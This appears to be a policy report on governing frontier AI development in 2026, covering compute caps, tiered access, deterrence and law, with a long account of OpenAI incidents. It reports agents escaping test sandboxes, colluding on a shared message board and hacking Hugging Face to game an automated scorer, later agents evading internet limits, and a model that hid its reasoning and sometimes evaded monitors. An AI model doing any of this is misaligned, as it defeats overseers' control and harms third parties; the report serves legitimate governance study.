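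The 14-day rule is harder to check, because a few researchers could break it by asking the new model for help. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (LessWrong user annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer save versions of the model throughout training and send an auditor a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Staff could then use each version only for safety testing for a set period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90.

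The rule would cover a model family once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements would add up, so a company could not use them to avoid the rule. Training could continue during the wait. The author worries that a ban on further training would lead developers to save fewer versions for testing, and that better methods would accumulate and produce a sudden jump in capability afterward. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one version, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

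A fingerprint proves when a version existed, but not that nobody used it. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on research needs audited records of computing power. Without them, a company could comply on the machines that auditors watch and break the rule on the others. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would log every job, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

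Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would not hold up against a company determined to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the rule allows. That would still be far below the 64 percent in their example, so a cap could slow research considerably even with imperfect checks.

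Auditors also need real access. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Where safety work ends

Anthropic's 14-day rule, Amodei's proposed law and the cap on research computing all treat safety work more leniently than capabilities work, but the boundary between the two is blurred. For example, training a model to stop faking its test results makes it both safer and a better programmer. During Anthropic's 14 days, the company itself decides whether a project counts as safety or capabilities work.

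Larsen and Dean would count a project as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They concede that they cannot define this precisely, and would have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies had not classified as capabilities work. Their definition makes cheating harder, but it would also slow some of the research that the extra time is supposed to allow.

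Companies could also move work outside the boundary. A company might ask an outside firm to use the company's model to generate training data, or train on the output of its customers' sessions, and count this as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would forbid both.

The group suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the computing power they reserve for safety, so that no one has to define safety research. A company would gain little by disguising capabilities work as safety work, because its rivals would benefit from any advance too. But researchers might then avoid testing their ideas on the company's newest systems, for fear of revealing how they work, and the results would be less useful. The group would therefore start by requiring companies to reserve about 5 percent of their computing power for safety, low enough to do little harm if they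 spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the requirement to about 25 percent once the work was advancing safety more than capabilities.

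## The case for governing release, access and response instead of building

Limits on AI capability and the speed of development give governments authority over research inside companies. Some people consider that authority more dangerous than the research. They would leave companies largely free to build and regulate what people do with the results.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to remain in control. They argue that regulators should concentrate on use, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers.

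### Where the harm happens

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a criminal who wants to trick an employee with a fake email. The criminal might ask a model to gather details from social media profiles and then to write a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself. The criminal's own software combines the steps, and the model gets no information about whether the message is for marketing or for fraud. Training the model to refuse such requests would stop it from helping some criminals, but honest customers would lose a useful tool.

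So they would place the main defenses further downstream, in filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would rely on controlling dangerous materials and equipment and screening orders for synthetic biology products. These measures also work against attackers who use no AI and against models from countries that ignore American rules. A limit on building cannot affect a model that someone else has already built.

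The argument is weaker when no user intends harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the idea of a model turning catastrophically against its developers as speculative. They expect organizations to trust a system with important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. But models can do damage before anyone decides to trust them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another American AI company (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*).

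### The same skill on both sides

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer of the security company Aisle, gives the best argument for restricting models that are good at hacking. Elite government hackers hardly need such a model, but it gives many less skilled people access to years of expertise. Restrictions slow its spread and raise attackers' costs.

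Baloo nevertheless opposes them, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding it to exploit it. Defenders are also short of time, staff and money, and have to follow rules that attackers ignore. She thinks the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Courts and officials later rolled the controls back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

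The Hugging Face break-in is a recent example. The company's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models blocked the work, because investigating an attack means submitting the attacker's commands and code. The team instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Ondrejka, whose company sells AI software to the military, acknowledges a commercial interest in looser access rules, but the account of the blocked work comes from Hugging Face's disclosure.

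Saxe (2026) adds in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can strip out their safety training. Restricting hosted models would therefore hurt defenders more than attackers.

All this is good evidence against crude restrictions on access, but it counts against a limit on building only if somebody exceeds the limit. If no country built a model with dangerous hacking skills, defenders would have much less need for such a model. But if the United States adopted a limit and China ignored it, defenders would face attackers with better tools than their own.

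Defenders do not always gain as much as attackers from the same model. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can use a new ability at once, without the slow process organizations go through to adopt new software. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious hacking were "months away" from broad availability. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* names old systems and slow patching as the weakest points. A large software company can scan its code with the newest model before release, but a rural hospital may take months to install a fix that already exists. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for better security at hospitals, schools and power grids, and admit that the US government has done little of this so far.

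### The regulator as a danger

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous AI ability rare would therefore have to keep tightening its rules. It might start by licensing releases, then forbid open weights, then restrict where researchers can travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of the first step where they would stop.

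Scher and colleagues share some of this pessimism, so their proposed treaty would also ban much research. They think the danger justifies the intrusion, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into defenses that still work after the controls fail. A country that relies on keeping dangerous models scarce may neglect those defenses, and a single leak of weights or a cheaper training method could then leave it exposed.

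Kapoor and Narayanan also object on principle. They argue that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as a forecast of superintelligence. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban. But applied strictly, it would stop a government from acting on any disputed warning, including one that later proved correct.

Critics of Amodei's November outline made this argument more bluntly. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also predicted that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so they would burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier but not a small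 firm that builds products on other companies' models. The worry about officials is stronger, since Amodei would let regulators block releases based on judgments that are hard to check.

Much of the disagreement is about self-improvement. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Estimates of what AI can and cannot do that are based on earlier technologies would then be useless.

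Narayanan doubts that the loop is close. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving them the hard-to-define work between tasks. He points to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI research may be gaining more from AI than these teams are.

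But Narayanan thinks the balance of control could break if companies removed people from the process completely. He calls this closed loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, also supports laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development, though it argues that fear of self-improvement is leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a sickness. Both critics would thus accept a rule on building, provided it is triggered by the loss of human control and not by a level of capability.

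### Access by tier

Rules on access can treat users differently. Toh and Jain set a ceiling on what anyone may build and divide the systems below it into three tiers. Anyone could anonymously download Tier 1 models, which are meant for learning. Researchers and businesses would use Tier 2 models under controls that increase with capability, from license terms to identity checks and monitoring. Only vetted organizations could use Tier 3, the frontier, through services that record their activity and can cut them off.

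A regulator would rate each system on four scales: capability, autonomy, the seriousness of errors in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a company could not get lighter rules by calling a powerful agent educational. Autonomy runs from level 0, where a system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources or start other agents. For example, a homework tutor of modest ability might be able to act for days on a student's behalf with control over outside accounts. Its purpose suggests Tier 1, but its level 3 autonomy pushes it toward Tier 3.

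Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak, that some developers will publish theirs anyway, and that restricting frontier models concentrates power in fewer hands. They expect tiers to make the spread of dangerous models slower and more expensive.

OpenAI already sorts customers in a similar way to decide who can use its models' hacking skills. It began in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which used automated identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). The current program, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialized models for authorized attacks that test a system's security. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal statements of purpose.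 Security companies can also use the models on behalf of clients, but the clients do not get access themselves, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

The two levels differ greatly on the most sensitive work. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an internal test in which OpenAI asked models to chain exploits, bypass logins and gain higher privileges on a system.

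| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95% |

On these requests, defenders in Blue get almost nothing beyond what ordinary customers get. Some security researchers say this puts defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). But the test covers only what OpenAI means to withhold from Blue, so it shows little about how useful Blue is for routine defense.

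About 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval by early September, when OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The offer gives priority to water utilities, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. The program's open-source work gives some idea of what access can achieve. Across 65 projects, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page counts 1,885 possible flaws, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted, equal to about a quarter of the possible flaws. Some of the reports may prove wrong, but better models will find flaws faster than volunteers can review the repairs.

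Tiered access only restricts customers, so it does nothing about a model that escapes during testing. OpenAI goes further in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, where it asks governments to require developers, hosting services, companies that deploy models and users to secure the systems they control. It treats the pace of frontier development as a separate matter that also needs government action. US policy has so far concentrated on release. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, calls for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with the models most capable of hacking before releasing them.

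### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also rely on the threat of a response instead of a legal limit on building. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this for rival states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

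Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. In their view, this threat should deter every government from trying, and the great powers are already in this position. The three reject a pause triggered by dangerous abilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. They would still restrict chips and weights to keep them from terrorists, so the freedom to build would belong mainly to states.

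A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project does need a threshold on building. Nuclear deterrence punishes use, so the United States and the Soviet Union could each build thousands of warheads without provoking retaliation. Sabotage only works before the rival succeeds, so building has to trigger it. To avoid an attack, governments also need to know which projects would provoke one. The clearest candidate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. This amounts to a limit on development enforced by sabotage instead of inspection.

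David Abecassis, who later helped write the treaty proposal with Scher, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such a recursion could move too fast for rivals to recognize it and react, so the line would have to come earlier. Jason Ross Arnold made a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that governments would mostly watch chips and data centers, and could miss an advance that came from better algorithms. They could also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it.

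Deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, since nuclear powers have never spelled out everything that would make them fire. But a false alarm under MAIM could lead to an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. A rival government would already have to guess whether Claude's share of Anthropic's research is ordinary automation or the start of a recursion. Agreed limits and inspections would reduce the guessing, but they are also the core of the treaty that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

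### What the law covers now

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates models that companies place on the European market. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

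The rule that presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations applies slightly earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they will often know before training ends. Notifying the Commission does not stop training, and the developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size.

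The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It also excludes models used only for scientific research. Whether these exclusions cover a dangerous test inside a company is disputed, and the July break-in made the question urgent.

A company can argue that the exclusion covers tests of an unreleased model. But the Act requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main pretraining run. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, which does not describe an escape well. The developer's case is strongest for a model it never intends to sell, though the Act's non-binding preamble states that models with systemic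 risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months.

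None of this requires companies to get permission to build. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. An escape that damaged only computers would have to be reported on other grounds, for example if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

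## Whether the danger begins before release: the OpenAI events of July to September 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was still testing them. Rules on release assume that the serious harm from a model comes once outsiders can use it, and the break-in tests that assumption. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI had reason to think that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. How it handled Astra is some of the best evidence so far of what a company does when its own threshold requires it to slow development.

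### The break-in

OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that, to find the most the models could do, it had weakened their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. It had tried to keep the agents (copies of a model, each working on a task by itself) cut off from the internet and from one another. Over several days the agents got around these limits, began to cooperate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers.

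The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Few agents gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face.

The models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details for the company's messaging system and a limited amount of private data. They also used accounts on four other services without permission and gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. It later shut down and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage.

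OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion by its own models. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand what that behavior meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its models on July 20. By then, The Decoder reported, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

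Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, these agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. The most common motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to trick it. The investigators found little sign that agents wanted to deceive people.

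The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but worked on its terms. Their agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread or whether the planned repairs were good enough. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. They therefore give strong evidence about what the agents did but almost none about how OpenAI should have prevented it.

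### Which rules would have applied

A rule on release would not have applied to the model mainly responsible, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, puts its share of the activity at roughly 5 percent.

The trouble had also begun before the evaluation. OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that agents probed off-limits systems and sent unauthorized messages increasingly often as training went on. Training rewarded some of the cheating. A rule that applied only once testing began would have come too late to prevent this.

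OpenAI's own threshold for development would not have helped either, because the company had placed no model at the Critical level before Astra. A capability limit strict enough to prevent the break-in would have had to prohibit a model of about the same scale as Sol, which customers could already use. Scher and colleagues would accept such a limit, since their proposed treaty sets its ceiling far below the frontier. For a government unwilling to set a limit that low, the July incident mainly supports conditions on how companies train and test models.

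Some evidence suggests that such conditions could have worked. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the setup it uses for customers in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during the same test. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. OpenAI made both estimates in hindsight, and its investigators had improved their monitors specifically to catch the behavior seen in July. Still, a company can keep monitoring a model when it relaxes the model's refusals for a test.

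Isolation is less reassuring, because OpenAI had checked the test environment and believed it was secure, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. An inspector might well have approved the environment in June.

### Astra from August 7 to September 3

The break-in led OpenAI to stop some training before it had any finding about Astra. On August 6, after several days of testing, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described tighter requirements for training.

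| Date | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, including some Astra training, for two weeks; research runs in which models could execute code or use internet tools | A restricted way of running code, fairly quickly; other work case by case |
| August 7 | Astra work that fell short of the stronger security controls | Astra work that met them |
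| August 18 | A significant number of Astra jobs; the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations; safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the secure environments |
| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| September 3 | Astra's most advanced hacking skills, for most customers | General release of Astra |

The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so the longest delay mostly affected the next models, not the one customers received in September.

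The August 18 requirements covered monitoring, security and alignment. OpenAI now had automated monitors check all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. For Astra, the monitors covered every use of tools. If the monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. It also began requiring stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. Sol was only at the High level, so OpenAI had in effect decided that the old threshold for safeguards during development was too high.

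On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests run by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and OpenAI released the model two days later. A small group of testers got access to its advanced hacking skills first, with approved defenders in the Daybreak program to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

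### How much the threshold did

The threshold arguably worked. OpenAI had written its framework long before it had a model like Astra, and it acted when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It stopped work that did not meet the new controls, even though Astra was still inside the company. A rule that applied only at release would have required none of this. The new controls stayed in place after work resumed, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

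But the threshold only required better safeguards and never limited what OpenAI could build. OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged whether it had met them and needed no outsider's agreement to continue. It restarted the large run three weeks after the August 7 announcement and released Astra less than four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI also had money at stake, since it regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The broadest halt of the summer, the two-week pause in training, was a response to the break-in and not to a capability threshold.

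The August hold was a conditional development gate, and OpenAI itself controlled it. Because OpenAI finished its safeguards within weeks, the episode does not show what it would have done if they had taken a year while rivals kept training. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause because rivals could keep training in the meantime.

The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident, with tempting targets that the models had no permission to attack. Sol, without its normal safeguards, went after them in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did.

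Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there, which made it harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it broke security restrictions less often than Sol. Then, on September 28, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, published a study in which Astra misbehaved more often than Sol and an earlier model. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks in simulations at significantly higher rates. The two sets of tests used different scenarios, so both results may be accurate. An outside judge who had the institute's results might still have delayed Astra's release longer.

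### The September failures

The next failure came on September 20, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted the large run. An agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, a task unrelated to hacking. It got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. No damage was reported, but OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

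The monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, according to Inc. Russia. But this was of limited use, because the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it or who should do so. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that someone stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

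OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, a broader halt than it had ordered in August, and abandoned the model involved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape its research environments. They found more previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on October 1. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It counts from the day of the incident, although it did not announce the wider halt until about five days later.

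Both of OpenAI's company-wide halts followed incidents. Rules on response did more to stop work that summer than any capability threshold did, but they took effect only after something had gone wrong.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

During the September pause, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse at staying within its instructions and at telling users truthfully what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, while AFP reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all. Both are partly right, because OpenAI plans to use the same underlying model for further reinforcement learning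 and for later versions of GPT-6.

The release check on GPT-6.1 worked in that testers found the faults and customers never received the model, but it left OpenAI free to keep building on it. With the first Astra, the Critical threshold slowed development for a few weeks, but customers still got the model. GPT-6.1 failed because of its behavior rather than its capabilities, so even a well-chosen capability threshold might have let it through.

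Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside and outside the company. "But when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar," Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reprinted. A higher bar for customers makes sense if customers are the main source of danger, but many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

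### Beyond one company

Other companies had the same problem. In late July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during testing, according to B360 Nepal. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported similar escapes at Meta. It also cited 19 unsanctioned actions that the AI Security Institute recorded during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most of that activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two actions involved Sol.

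Many of these incidents happened in tests that pushed models to hack, sometimes with safeguards turned down, so they may exaggerate the danger of ordinary internal use. The September escape is an exception because it happened during a search task. The visits to US government websites that OpenAI disclosed that month are another, because the agents were gathering information and went beyond their instructions. In one case, an agent posted freely available data from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agents appear to have obtained only public information.

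These events show that harm can begin before release, but not how often development causes it, because companies decide what to disclose and when. OpenAI apologized to Australia for taking too long to share its findings about agents that had accessed government websites there. By late October, it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

The two OpenAI cases also do little to settle the larger dispute. The July agents were trying to get a better test score and did limited damage, which neither confirms the forecast that a more capable model would try to take power nor is strong evidence against it. The two cases are also not independent, because OpenAI had the recent break-in in mind when it tightened its rules for Astra. A company without such a recent incident might take the same threshold much less seriously.

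Pauses elsewhere are equally hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training, and noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Either concern about safety or a wish to look responsible to investors could explain these decisions, and a delay of a few weeks is too small a sacrifice to show which one did.

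Outside investigators could settle some of this if companies let them study causes and repairs as well as the agents' behavior. METR called for independent investigations of root causes soon after the July break-in. In October, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and by then training had been running again for three weeks.

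## How a development gate is designed and whether capability can be measured in time

OpenAI learned that Astra might have Critical hacking ability only after it had built the model and tested it for several days. A development gate is meant to stop a company before such a model exists. To design one, a government or a company has to decide what the threshold is for, what to measure and when, how large a safety margin to leave, who will judge the results, and under what condition the gate reopens.

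### From a harm to a number

Current thresholds mostly start from a harm, and a company that follows the method of Koessler and colleagues works back from a tolerable level of risk to the ability that would produce it. The resulting threshold depends heavily on the inputs. In an invented example, ten groups of novices try to make a biological weapon each year. With only a search engine, 5 percent of them succeed in the laboratory, and 2 percent of those kill large numbers of people. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. A model that raises laboratory success to 25 percent raises the expected number to 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. A government willing to tolerate one attack in forty years would set the threshold at 12.5 percent laboratory success. With twenty groups, the same tolerance gives a threshold of 6.25 percent, barely above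 the 5 percent that novices reach with a search engine.

Companies can measure only the novices' success rate, through what the Frontier Model Forum calls threat simulations. Estimates of the number of groups and the chance that laboratory success leads to mass deaths have to come from intelligence reports and expert judgment.

A gate built from a list of known harms also requires someone to think of each harm in advance. In OpenAI's experience, new abilities have often come as a surprise. The company expects its next models to gain more of them, but does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The gate would let such abilities through, which is the main argument for also limiting some measure of general ability.

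### Choosing what to measure

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, list criteria for defining capabilities work under a law that would cap the computing power spent on it. The criteria suit almost any quantity a gate might use. Limiting the quantity should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies relabel their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

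Training compute is easy to agree on, because anyone with the records can count operations, and a company knows the total before it trains anything. Its weakness is that the same number of operations produces more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient annually. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵, in a year, and 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years. The requirement falls to 10²⁵ when 6ᵗ = 10, so *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. After that, a developer could build the same capability with less than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

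A regulator could divide the threshold by six each year to keep covering the same capability. A threshold of 10²⁵ would then fall to about 2.8 × 10²³ after two years, and the rule would cover many developers it was never meant for.

The 15-month figure depends on the efficiency estimate. With the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the capability would take about 25 months to become trainable with compute below the line. Gains may also be smaller on smaller training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. If developers measure efficiency gains on their largest runs, a company training under a compute line would gain less than the headline rate implies. Davidson thinks the distortion is probably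 small, but was considering a different question, whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion.

Kaplan, an AI company insider, reported that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities and that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. IT之家 reports that many of the 2026 models that stayed under 10²⁶ operations were far below it. A compute threshold can therefore miss frontier models, and outsiders may not notice.

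### Loss and the models it would miss

Pretraining loss reflects efficiency gains that compute does not. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code. The model predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss falls as it gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means that it gave the correct token a geometric average probability of roughly 40 percent, assuming the usual natural logarithms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* puts the first ChatGPT model at about 0.99. OpenAI's models began regularly solving mathematics problems that had been open for years once their loss fell to around 0.76, or a probability of 47 percent.

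*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore argues for loss as a measure that developers could share and build safety standards on. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure loss was exactly the right measure but called it "directionally much better than just compute".

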